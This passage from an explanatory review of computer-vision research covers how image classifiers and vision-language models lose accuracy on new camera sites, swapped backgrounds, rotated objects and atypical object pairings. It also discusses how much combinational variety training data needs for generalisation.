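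Finding the animal transferred to new cameras much better than identifying it. A network that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77% at known cameras and 71% at new ones, and about 85% at both when it could use the whole burst of photos. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, explains that wildlife systems now usually use a general detector to find the animal and a separate classifier to label the cropped image.

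Part of the gap may exist because the new cameras took harder pictures. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested several models on the same two groups of pictures, including CLIP without any training on them. All the cameras were equally new to CLIP, yet it got 39.1% of the pictures from the "known" cameras right and 34.7% of those from the "new" ones. Two relatives of CLIP showed gaps of about five and seven points. These gaps can't simply be subtracted from the 2018 gap, because the models were wrong most of the time, but they suggest that unfamiliarity does not explain all of it.

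Santamaria and colleagues also trained models on pictures from the known cameras. The best was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife, which got 91.7% right at the known cameras and 84.5% at the new ones. The cropped classifier of 2018 got 91.9% and 80.4%. The loss seems to have shrunk from about 11 points to about 7, though the comparison is rough because Santamaria and colleagues left out some of the pictures.

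### Wildlife models in new regions

*WildIng* tested a version of CLIP with a small trainable part, trained on pictures from the Serengeti in Africa. The model labelled 84.77% of new Serengeti pictures correctly but only 16.17% of pictures from cameras in the American Southwest.

Most of this fall is hard to interpret because the test mixes unfamiliar places with species that the model had not trained on. The African pictures cover 46 classes and the American ones 16, and the two lists differ. CLIP chooses the label whose description best matches the picture, so it can try to identify a species it has no training pictures of. It was more accurate on the American pictures before the African training (34.7%) than after it. Santamaria and colleagues' model, which also compares the picture with a written description of each animal, reached 40.0%.

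Fergus tested the latest version of DeepFaune, a classifier built on pictures from more than 50 French partners, on 20,212 hand-checked pictures from a British volunteer project. It got 56.5% right when it had to name the exact species and 91.4% when the scoring accepted its own broader labels, such as "squirrel" for a red squirrel. A version that Fergus had retrained on British pictures got 88.8%, which was not significantly different from 91.4%. Most of DeepFaune's apparent failure in Britain therefore came from missing labels. With the broader scoring, its accuracy could have fallen by no more than 8.6 points between France and Britain, even if it were perfect in France. Older models did worse. In a study of Canadian parks that Fergus cites, the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones.

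Average accuracy over many cameras can hide large differences between them. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures and names of living things, on images from 546 cameras on several continents. The model received a list of the species to expect at each camera but no further training. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162.

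Training the model on a camera's own pictures did not reliably help. Jeon and colleagues trained it on everything a camera had taken so far and tested it on the next period. At the 20 cameras for which they give individual results, average accuracy was 75.8% without this training and 53.2% with it. They attribute the drop to the small and uneven number of pictures per species, and to changes in the scenery and animals from one period to the next. When they updated only a small part of the network and used a loss that allows for rare species, accuracy rose to 82.2%. Because scenery and animals change over time, even a fixed camera can produce unfamiliar contexts. Beery and colleagues had mixed odd and even days to keep such seasonal changes out of their comparison.

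### Swapped and rare backgrounds

Camera traps change many things at once, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, then cut out the object in each test picture and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In one test set the new background came from the same class, and in another it came from a random class. Both sets carry the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a classifier depends on the background's class.

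Accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on random backgrounds than on same-class backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. Comparing random backgrounds with the original pictures instead would have made the loss look much larger. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 96.2% of the original pictures right, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Of the roughly 20 points it lost, 14 came from pasting the object onto another background of the same class and only 6 from making that background random.

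Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, which suggested that progress on ordinary tests might reduce the problem.

It has not removed it. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They took 1,137 ImageNet pictures, replaced the object in each with plausible scenery, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure how far each new object was from the one that belonged there, they used the last layer of ten trained classifiers, where each class has its own list of weights. For classes *i* and *j* with weight lists *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is

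*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (|*u*ᵢ| |*u*ⱼ|)

which is small when a classifier looks for similar features in both classes. They put the distances from the ten models on a common scale and averaged them. In every model, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs.

The trend holds on average, but on a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, distant objects were easier to recognise than close ones. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the meanings of the class names instead, the curves looked quite different. The loss seems to depend on how classifiers group classes by appearance rather than on how odd a pairing would seem to a person.

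Unedited photographs of animals give losses of a similar size. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet, with SigLIP2, which learned to match pictures with text. They tested both on whole pictures and on crops that an automatic detector had made:

| Test pictures | ConvNeXt, whole picture | ConvNeXt, cropped | SigLIP2, whole picture | SigLIP2, cropped |
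|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% |

On whole pictures, ConvNeXt lost 15.6 points of accuracy on rare backgrounds and SigLIP2 lost 9.5. Cropping reduced these losses to 11.5 and 7.9, so most of the loss remained even with little background in view. The rare backgrounds are ones on which CLIP had already done much worse, which may exaggerate the loss for models that resemble CLIP.

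### Household objects at odd angles

ObjectNet, in the last row of the table, is a test set that Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019. Paid workers used a phone app to photograph household objects, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. The best classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on those shared classes than on ImageNet.

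Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that ImageNet pictures often show a single object, usually from close up, while ObjectNet pictures show several, so a network might fail by labelling the wrong object. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 pictures and ran classifiers on the boxes alone, which recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of the published loss. When Borji ran his own code on both the boxes and the full pictures, the gain was 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. A large loss remained on ObjectNet, but Borji found that many of its pictures are hard even for people.

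The newer results in the table show, as neither study could, that models with similar accuracy on familiar pictures can lose very different amounts in unfamiliar contexts. ConvNeXt and SigLIP2 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but on whole ObjectNet pictures ConvNeXt loses 57 points and SigLIP2 loses 21. Janouskova and colleagues then combined the crop and the whole picture by taking the answer with the higher confidence, after adjusting for how clearly the detector had found an object. This raised SigLIP2's accuracy on ObjectNet to 64.0%, higher than with either input alone.

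ObjectNet varies the background and the rotation together. Michael Alcorn and colleagues (2019) were among several groups who found that networks did much worse on familiar objects in unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with people on 51 objects rendered from three-dimensional models without any background. Each viewer saw an object upright or rotated and chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

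Both people and networks found upright objects easy, and four of the five vision-only networks labelled all of them correctly. On rotated objects, the best of these networks labelled 70.1% correctly, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time. The researchers chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, mislabelled them, which biased the test against networks. On the other 51, the best network still got 82%, while people were almost always right.

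Among vision-language models available in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7% of the rotated objects right, nearly as many as people, but versions of GPT-4 and Claude did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

### Objects without their usual neighbours

The largest loss of accuracy linked to neighbouring objects comes from a very small test. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from an existing benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. They kept each picture and the correct answer but asked about a different object. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle, which was also there. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, and neither was there.

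Four vision-language models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones. F1 combines how often a model's "yes" or "no" is right with how many of the true cases it finds. The new questions ask about different objects in the same pictures. Those objects may be smaller or harder to see, which could explain some of the drop, though Li, Ling and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain it because the pictures are the same. With only 50 questions, a score near 60 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is far too little to account for the drop.

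The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures. For questions with the answer "yes", the researchers considered only objects from the smaller half by area. They gave GPT-5 a list of the other things in the picture and kept the objects it predicted would be absent. For questions with the answer "no", they picked absent objects that CLIP rated as a good match for a similar scene. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.55, GPT-5 scored 78.61, and most of the others scored between 60 and 77. These scores therefore reflect the difficulty of recognising small objects as well as unexpected ones. GPT-5's score may also be lower because it helped choose questions that contradicted its own predictions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is not a guide to later models.

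In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) asked models to name an object in a marked part of a picture. They used an image generator to replace the original object with another of the same kind, or with a different object that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one example, they replaced a laptop in an office with a large piece of ham.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy was about 0.8 for the original objects and for replacements of the same kind, about 0.5 for different objects that fitted the scene well, and about 0.4 for different objects that fitted less well. Most of the loss therefore appeared even when the new object fitted the scene, and a poor fit lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1. The gap between 0.8 and 0.5 may partly reflect how hard the generated objects were to name.

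When Merlo and colleagues covered the surroundings with visual noise, models got better at naming the objects that fitted the scene worst. When they put moderate noise over the object itself, accuracy fell to 0.5 for original objects and almost to zero for different ones. The models could often still name a hidden laptop on a desk, presumably because they inferred it from the desk.

A larger study appeared in November 2026. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical each pair of objects is in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. For two kinds of object, *i* and *j*, their measure is

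NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[ *p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*)) ] / (−log *p*(*i*, *j*))

where *p*(*i*) is the share of pictures that contain object *i* and *p*(*i*, *j*) the share that contain both. It ranges from −1 for pairs that never appear together to 1 for pairs that always do. If toasters were in 1% of pictures, microwaves in 2% and both in 0.5%, the value would be about 0.61. If only 0.01% contained both, it would be about −0.08.

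They then tested models on photographs of objects with their most typical partners and with their least typical ones. Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with atypical partners. Only related models can be compared, because different types of model perform different tasks and are scored differently. Bigger networks helped somewhat, as a larger version of one object detector had a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 9.5 for the smaller version. More training pictures did not help. OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion pairs of pictures and text, had a gap of 11.0 points, compared with 9.5 for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

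Photographs rarely contain the most unusual pairs of objects, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 artificial scenes with up to five neighbours around an object. They took DINOv3, a network that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and trained it further on COCO. It scored 88.6 with four typical neighbours and 48.0 with four atypical ones. With no neighbours, it scored above 90 even on unusual backgrounds, so the loss on these scenes came mainly from the other objects.

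### How people use context

People also depend on context. In the research that Merlo and colleagues review, people have more trouble processing an object that is unexpected in its scene, and they look longest at things that fit a scene either very well or very badly. A fair comparison with classifiers would therefore also measure how much accuracy people lose in unfamiliar contexts.

People lost very little accuracy in the artificial scenes. Gairola and colleagues asked them to list everything they could identify in 100 scenes where the object had no neighbours and 100 where it had only neighbours that never accompany it in COCO. People named the object in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second, while the DINOv3 network fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Poor rendering is therefore unlikely to have caused the network's errors, since people could see the objects well enough.

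When Ollikka and colleagues showed each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. With no time limit, people took about two seconds on average. Hurried people still made different mistakes from the networks, so the networks don't simply behave like people with too little time. But the extra time evidently lets people do something that the networks in the test, which process each picture in a single pass, could not.

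Vision-language models differ in whether context helps them. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two models objects in their full scene and on a plain grey background, with eight names to choose from. LLaVA 1.5 got 62% right with the scene and 71% without it, while InternVL3.5 got 91% and 76%. Seven of the eight names belonged to typical objects from other kinds of scene, so a model could often have found the answer from the scene alone. This may explain some of InternVL's gain from the scene, but LLaVA did worse with the scene despite this help.

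The two models could also infer the scene from a single object. Like people, they distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes more reliably than they identified the exact type of room or landscape. Vilas and colleagues found that objects made a scene easier to guess if they were common in it or rarely found elsewhere, and the same properties help people. Models have learned many of the same links between objects and scenes as people, but people seem better at disregarding those links when the object itself is clear.

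### How much of the loss comes from memorising

These experiments support premise 3 as a claim about accuracy, at least for most of the models tested. They give much less support to its claim that memorising is the cause. Beery and colleagues suspected rote pattern-matching, but all the studies measured accuracy. None reports memorisation scores for its training pictures or compares a network that had memorised its exceptions with one that had not. The causal claim depends on the theorem and the Waterbirds experiments described earlier.

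Several of the results fit causes other than memorisation better. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks labelled 40% to 50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Storing the labels of particular training pictures could not have helped much with new ones, so the networks had learned general links between scenery and classes. Bersch and colleagues found the same kind of link in models trained on ordinary pictures. When a model was given only the background and chose the wrong class, that class was among the 25 most similar to the right one about a quarter of the time, roughly nine times as often as chance. Setpal and Liu showed that a network can learn such shortcuts without any exceptions to memorise.

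Some failures happen after the network has found the object. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of patches, and Bersch and colleagues worked out which label each patch supported in one such model. In some of its wrong answers, many patches supported the correct label but the final answer did not match it. Giving the patches more weight in the final answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although this was measured on the same pictures used to develop the method. Errors of this kind did not become much more common as the backgrounds grew stranger. Most of the additional errors came from pictures in which few patches supported the correct label, where the network had apparently not recognised the object at all.

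The failures with rotated objects can't come from the background, because there was none. A network that has seen chairs almost only upright might fail on an upturned one because it stored upright chairs, or because it learned general features that only upright chairs have, and the test can't distinguish the two. Other, more mundane causes are missing labels in DeepFaune, several objects in one picture in ObjectNet, harder pictures from some cameras, and traces of pasting.

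Memorising remains a plausible cause of the lost accuracy in some cases. Jeon and colleagues trained a model on one camera's pictures, and it did worse on pictures from the next period. Many species had only a few training pictures, and according to the long-tail theory, networks should memorise labels when examples are that scarce. A memorised picture of a fox beside one bush would be of little use after the bush had lost its leaves.

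Gairola and colleagues trained DINOv3 on pictures into which they had pasted extra objects, preferring neighbours that were unusual for the scene. In artificial scenes, this removed the 22.2-point accuracy gap between objects with typical and atypical neighbours. In real photographs, the gap shrank from 5.5 to 3.9 points. The result from real photographs is the safer guide, because some of the added training scenes came from the same generator as the artificial test scenes. The improvement is compatible with both explanations. Unusual pairings weaken the link between an object and its neighbours, and they also turn rare exceptions into ordinary training examples that the network no longer needs to memorise.

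A more direct test would keep the pictures the same and change only how much the network memorises. Bayat and colleagues' memorisation-aware training did roughly this on Waterbirds and raised worst-group accuracy, though it also puts more weight on difficult pictures. If memorised exceptions cause much of the drop in accuracy at new cameras, the same training on pictures from the ten known cameras should reduce that drop.

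## How much variety the training data must contain

Premise 4 is that the training data must cover the contexts in which the objects to be classified will appear. How much variety this requires depends on what "cover" means.

### Counting the pairings

Coverage is the share of possible pairings of object and context that the training data contains. Suppose developers want a classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object against 50 backgrounds, in 24 poses and under 5 kinds of light. That makes 100 × 50 × 24 × 5 = 600,000 combinations. A collection of a million pictures, roughly the size of ImageNet, would hold fewer than two pictures of each combination even if they were spread evenly. Adding ten kinds of weather would raise the number of combinations to six million. Because of this kind of growth, Yuille and Liu doubted that collecting more pictures would solve the problem.

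The number of separate values is much smaller, at 100 + 50 + 24 + 5 = 179, or 189 with the weather. Premise 4 is therefore much harder to satisfy if a learner has to see the pairings than if it only has to see the values. If a network can learn what beaches look like from pictures of dogs and deckchairs on beaches, and what cows look like from pictures of cows in pastures, the training data don't need to include a cow on a beach.

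Including each object and each background in the training data isn't enough. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, "grass means cow" fits the data as well as any rule about the animals. Including every pairing of object and background isn't enough either, because a pairing may appear in only one picture. The Waterbirds training set contains all four pairings of bird and background, but a network can memorise the few pictures with the less common pairings without learning much from them.

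### More pictures or more pairings

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used simple images with two properties to recognise, such as a digit and its colour, and varied the number of pictures independently of the number of pairings between the properties. Each property has *n* possible values, and each value appears in only *k* training pairings, arranged in a cycle. With ten digits, ten colours and *k* = 2, digit 0 appears in colours 0 and 1, digit 1 in colours 1 and 2, and so on up to digit 9 in colours 9 and 0. The network is trained on these *n* × *k* pairings and tested on the other *n* × (*n* − *k*). The pictures also vary in ways the network doesn't have to recognise, such as position, so each pairing can supply many different pictures.

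The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights on coloured digits, abstract shapes, rendered solids and rendered animals against various backgrounds. For each network they kept the version that did best on the test pairings, which makes the results look better. Even so, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were almost always right on the pairings they had trained on but did badly on the others. Accuracy on digits dropped by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property dropped by only 3% to 17%, while accuracy on others dropped much further. This is consistent with the networks using an easy property as a cue to a harder one.

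Next the researchers tried more pictures of the same pairings, with *n* = 3 and *k* = 1. They went from 7,500 pictures to 30,000 on two of the datasets and up to 120,000 on two others. After a fourfold increase, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen pairings. With *k* = 1, each digit has its own colour, so no number of such pictures could show a network whether to identify the digit by its shape or its colour. The researchers ran a better test with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2 on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, and extra pictures of the same pairings didn't help there either.

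More varied pairings helped. On coloured digits, with 60,000 training pictures each time, a network that had seen each digit in four of the ten colours got 66.0% right on the unseen pairings, and one that had seen each digit in eight got 95.1%. Accuracy also improved when the researchers increased *n*, the number of digits and of colours, but kept *k*, the number of colours seen per digit, the same. This happened even though the share of pairings seen, *k*/*n*, falls as *n* grows. Two colours per digit is 40% coverage with five digits and 20% with ten. Having more values to tell apart apparently pushes a network harder to treat digit and colour separately, so the share of pairings seen is an incomplete measure of how varied the data is.

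Madan, Henry and colleagues had already found much the same for viewpoints in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020). They trained networks to identify both an object and the viewpoint it was seen from, using pictures that included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and rendered street scenes with five models of car. They held out some object-viewpoint pairings for testing, with each object and each viewpoint appearing in one of them. They then trained on a growing share of the remaining pairings while keeping the total number of pictures fixed. Accuracy on the held-out pairings rose substantially, and they checked that this wasn't simply because the training viewpoints had come closer to the test viewpoints.

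Accuracy on new pictures of the pairings seen in training fell somewhat as those pairings became more varied. An ordinary test set contains only seen pairings, so a developer who used one to compare the two kinds of training data would have chosen the less varied kind.

Madan and colleagues also found that two separate networks, one for the object and one for the viewpoint, did much better on unseen pairings than a single network that used the same layers for both tasks. The single network did as well or slightly better on seen pairings, but doubling its width didn't close the gap on unseen ones. In the networks that did well on unseen pairings, units near the end tended to respond to one kind of object whatever the viewpoint, or to one viewpoint whatever the object.

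### Three phases of learning

Uselis and colleagues also looked at what the networks had learned at each level of coverage. For each network, they trained a simple classifier on its representation using pictures of every pairing, including the ones the network had not seen. If this classifier succeeds, the representation contains the information, even if the network itself can't use it on new pairings. They found three phases:

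| Share of pairings seen | What the representation contains | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Too little to identify the values reliably, even for the classifier trained on every pairing | About the level of guessing |
| About 25% to 75% | Enough to identify every value, but without a regular structure | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | Enough to identify every value, in a regular structure | Above 90% on most datasets |

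The boundaries are rough, and in another passage Uselis and colleagues start the middle phase at 10%. In that phase the network has the information it needs but still mislabels many of the new pairings. Something similar happens on Waterbirds, where retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data recovers most of the lost accuracy.

### Why two pairings per value can be enough

The regular structure in the third phase has a simple definition. A representation is linearly factored if the numbers for a pairing are the sum of one list of numbers for the object and another for the context:

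*r*(cow, beach) = *u*(cow) + *v*(beach)

The cow's list is the same on every background, and the beach's list is the same behind every object. This makes it possible to work out an unseen pairing from three others:

*r*(horse, beach) = *r*(horse, grass) + *r*(cow, beach) − *r*(cow, grass)

If a representation is the sum of an object part and a context part, then adding horse on grass to cow on beach and subtracting cow on grass gives horse on beach. Uselis and colleagues proved that, for representations of this form, a simple classifier can label every pairing correctly if each object and each context appears in two training pairings. With ten objects and ten contexts, 20 pairings are therefore enough to label the other 80. For example, if object 1 appears in contexts 1 and 2, and object 2 in contexts 2 and 3, the formula gives object 1 in context 3. If object 3 appears in contexts 3 and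 4, the formula then gives object 1 in context 4, and the remaining pairings follow in the same way.

The proof relies on that circle, because two pairings per value are not always enough. Suppose the ten objects come in five couples, and each couple has two contexts of its own. Cows and sheep appear in meadows and barns, for example, while ferries and buoys appear in harbours and on the open sea. There are still 20 pairings, two for every value, but the formula can never give a cow in a harbour, because no object has appeared both on the farm and at sea. The pairings have to overlap so that they connect every object with every context, directly or through other pairings. Real photographs often fall into separate groups like these because the same few things appear together.

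The saving is much larger with more than two properties. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the size of the smallest sufficient set for *c* properties with *n* values each as 1 + *c*(*n* − 1) combinations. The set has one starting combination and one more for every other value, each of which changes a single property. For the example with 100 objects, the same count gives 176 combinations (1 + 99 + 49 + 23 + 4) out of 600,000.

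The 2026 paper also proves a converse. Suppose a classifier can learn from any one of these small sets, label every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever set it learned from. Then swapping grass for sand can't change its score for "cow" at all. Uselis and colleagues show that, for properties with two values each, the representation must then be linearly factored, and a change in one property must move it at right angles to a change in another. No real classifier gives exactly the same probabilities after retraining on different pictures, and the researchers describe that condition as an idealisation. Under these conditions, though, a linearly factored representation is the only way to generalise from so few pairings.

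### Where the structure comes from

The 2025 proof assumes a linearly factored representation, and the 2026 proof shows when a classifier must have one, but neither explains how a network acquires one in training. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from random weights developed this structure only after seeing more than about 75% of the pairings, when few unseen pairings were left to infer. A developer with 20 of 100 pairings would need a linearly factored network to infer the other 80, but 20 pairings are far too few to produce one.

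A network could instead learn the structure from a large and varied collection of pictures, then learn a new task from a few pairings. Uselis and colleagues tested this in 2025 on large pretrained models, including DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, and CLIP. From two pairings per value, they calculated a list of numbers for each value and used the lists to label the unseen pairings. In every dataset the best model got more than 90% right on at least one property, and all the models got more than 90% right on the background behind the rendered animals. Shape was often harder than colour, particularly for CLIP, and no model was perfect on everything.

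The pretrained models still needed varied training data. The researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier on top of it to recognise abstract shapes and their colours. The best model got 70% right after training on a quarter of the shape-colour pairings and 95% after training on 93% of them. All the pretrained models did better than the networks trained from scratch.

The 2026 paper measures how much of the structure models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families have. A sum of separate lists accounted for about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in their representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more of this structure also did better on unseen combinations. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the structure caused the better results, though the theory gives a reason to think it helps.

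### Two objects in one picture

A sum of lists can fail to distinguish pictures that show more than one object. A picture of a cow on grass beside a camel on sand and a picture of a camel on grass beside a cow on sand both add up to cow + camel + grass + sand, so the sum doesn't record which animal is on which surface. Keeping track of which properties belong together is called binding, and CLIP is poor at it when it matches pictures with captions.

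In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested whether networks can learn binding well enough to apply it to objects they have never seen. They trained CLIP-like models on artificial scenes of up to two objects, each a combination of property values such as a colour and a shape. They trained each model on a share of the possible objects and tested it on scenes containing only the others.

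The share of possible objects that the models had to see in training fell as the number of possible objects grew. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about 50% of them to do well. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest test, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance when the models had seen 30% of them to nearly perfect when they had seen 40%.

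This makes large problems more manageable than a fixed requirement of 75% would, but only up to a point. The share seems to have levelled off at around a third, while the number of objects kept rising, from about 200 to 750 and then to somewhere between 37,500 and 50,000. If a third also applied to the 600,000 combinations in the earlier example, a developer would have to collect 200,000 of them. The main experiments gave the models lists of symbols instead of pictures, so the exact shares may not carry over to photographs.

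A formula that multiplies the lists for different properties as well as adding them best described the representations of the models that succeeded, and it gives every combination a distinct result. When the researchers tried to predict CLIP's representations of scenes from the properties of the objects, they could recover which properties were present in new scenes, but for pictures they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. They concluded that CLIP handles each combination in its own way. This is close to what the critics mean by memorising, so it gives their charge some support, although the finding concerns which properties go together and not individual training pictures.

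### What web-scale collections leave out

Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web, but even a collection of that size can leave many combinations of objects and properties undescribed. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues counted which adjectives appeared with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pictures with captions. Most of the possible pairs never appeared, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Captions mention only part of what a picture shows, so the collection may well contain tiny seats that nobody described as tiny. But a model that learns by matching pictures with captions gets little help from a property that the caption leaves out.

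Uselis and colleagues also cite research that links a model's performance to how often each concept appears in its pretraining data. More data of the same kind may not fix the problem. In Gairola and colleagues' tests, a larger training set did not help CLIP with unusual neighbouring objects.

Web-scale training can still make a model robust on particular tasks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports that CLIP, with no training on Waterbirds, had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% on that dataset. On six tests with generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as snow, jungle and beach, its worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, and on three of them it beat every network trained specifically for the task. The paper attributes the dog results to the many pictures of dogs on the web, which would make these tests close to in-distribution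 for CLIP, and to the lack of a strong link between breed and setting.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, for example by looking for similar pictures in CLIP's training data. The two tasks also differ in other ways. The Waterbirds images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, and few captions would use its categories, "waterbird" and "landbird". If similarity to the training data is the reason, web-scale collections help mostly by covering more contexts, and the same model can still fail on a subject that people seldom photograph.

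### Making the missing pairings

Developers can also create pairings that nobody has photographed. The background-swapping method, called AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. Train a small network to mark which parts of a picture belong to the object. For Waterbirds, this took 287 pictures on which people had marked the bird roughly, square by square.
2. Cut the object out of every training picture and use an image generator to fill the hole in the background.
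3. During training, paste each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, after resizing, moving or rotating it a little.

A landbird from a forest can then appear on a lake that came from a picture of a duck. The researchers tested the method on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without its 240 exceptions. They measured accuracy on the worst group:

| Training method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
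|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting work by giving exceptions more influence, so they need training data that contains some. AutoBackSwap did almost as well without exceptions as with them. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered the score by only about two points, so the pasted pictures didn't have to be very realistic. Marking too little of the bird was much more harmful, presumably because pieces of one bird then stayed in the background and ended up behind another.

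Training with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy on the dog pictures from 34.5% to 72.5% in one test, but made almost no difference in another, where it was 89.1% with ordinary training and 88.9% with swapped backgrounds. The gain was larger on a set of generated pictures of vehicles, where worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

With background swapping, developers can meet premise 4 by collecting only the two common pairings, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, because swapping creates the other two. Without its original exceptions to those pairings, the Waterbirds training set has 4,555 birds and as many backgrounds, which makes more than 20 million possible combinations. Each type of background must still appear behind some object in the data before the method can reuse it, and swapping doesn't change the lighting on the object or which side faces the camera.

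### More camera angles

Viewpoint is harder to vary after a photograph is taken, since a picture of one side of an object doesn't show the other. *MOO* (Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra viewpoints help. The team rendered 1,000 cows with different coat patterns, each from 128 viewpoints, and trained networks on half of the cows to recognise individual animals. Given a picture of one of the other cows, a network had to rank the remaining pictures so that those of the same cow came first. A score of 100% means a perfect ranking. Telling one cow from another takes finer detail than telling a cow from a camel, so the results probably overstate the difficulty for an ordinary classifier.

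A network trained only on side views scored 13.0% when it had to match a side view with pictures from above. Training on both kinds of view raised this to 41.6%, which is still poor. On pictures from above alone, the network trained on both views scored 93.5%, despite having twice as many training pictures as a network trained only on views from above, which scored 99.6%. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained one network on all eight camera heights. It did reasonably well at every height, but worse at each one than a network trained for that height alone. They suggest that extra viewpoints don't teach such a network the animal's three-dimensional shape, which would let it relate one view to another.

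Grolleau and colleagues pretrained networks on the rendered cows and tested them, without further training, on overhead photographs of real cows. Pretraining on views that matched the cameras in use helped more than pretraining on the widest variety of views. Networks pretrained on views from above scored 32.1%, compared with 13.4% for those pretrained on all the views and 9.4% for those pretrained without the rendered cows.

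### What infants see

People learn categories from collections of examples that look very limited by machine-learning standards. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They identified every object from eight common categories, including cups, spoons and chairs. On average, a single object accounted for 48% of an infant's sightings of its category, and three objects accounted for 78%. An earlier diary study found the same pattern in one child, whose experience of ducks consisted mostly of a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Yet laboratory experiments show that infants between 6 and 12 months can already connect a familiar word with a picture of an object that is new to them.

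There were few objects but many views of them. An infant sees the same cup upright, upside down, on the floor and half hidden behind something else. Some of Ramirez and colleagues' pictures of a single object were nearly identical, and others had very little in common. Meals also happen in many places, such as at a table, in a car or in a park.

To test whether this mixture could help a machine, the researchers trained three small networks from scratch on a few thousand pictures or fewer. In one version of the training data, a single object supplied an outsized share of the pictures in its category, such as 35% instead of the 17% that an equal split among the category's six objects would give. The networks trained on the uneven data were slightly better at recognising new objects in every comparison.

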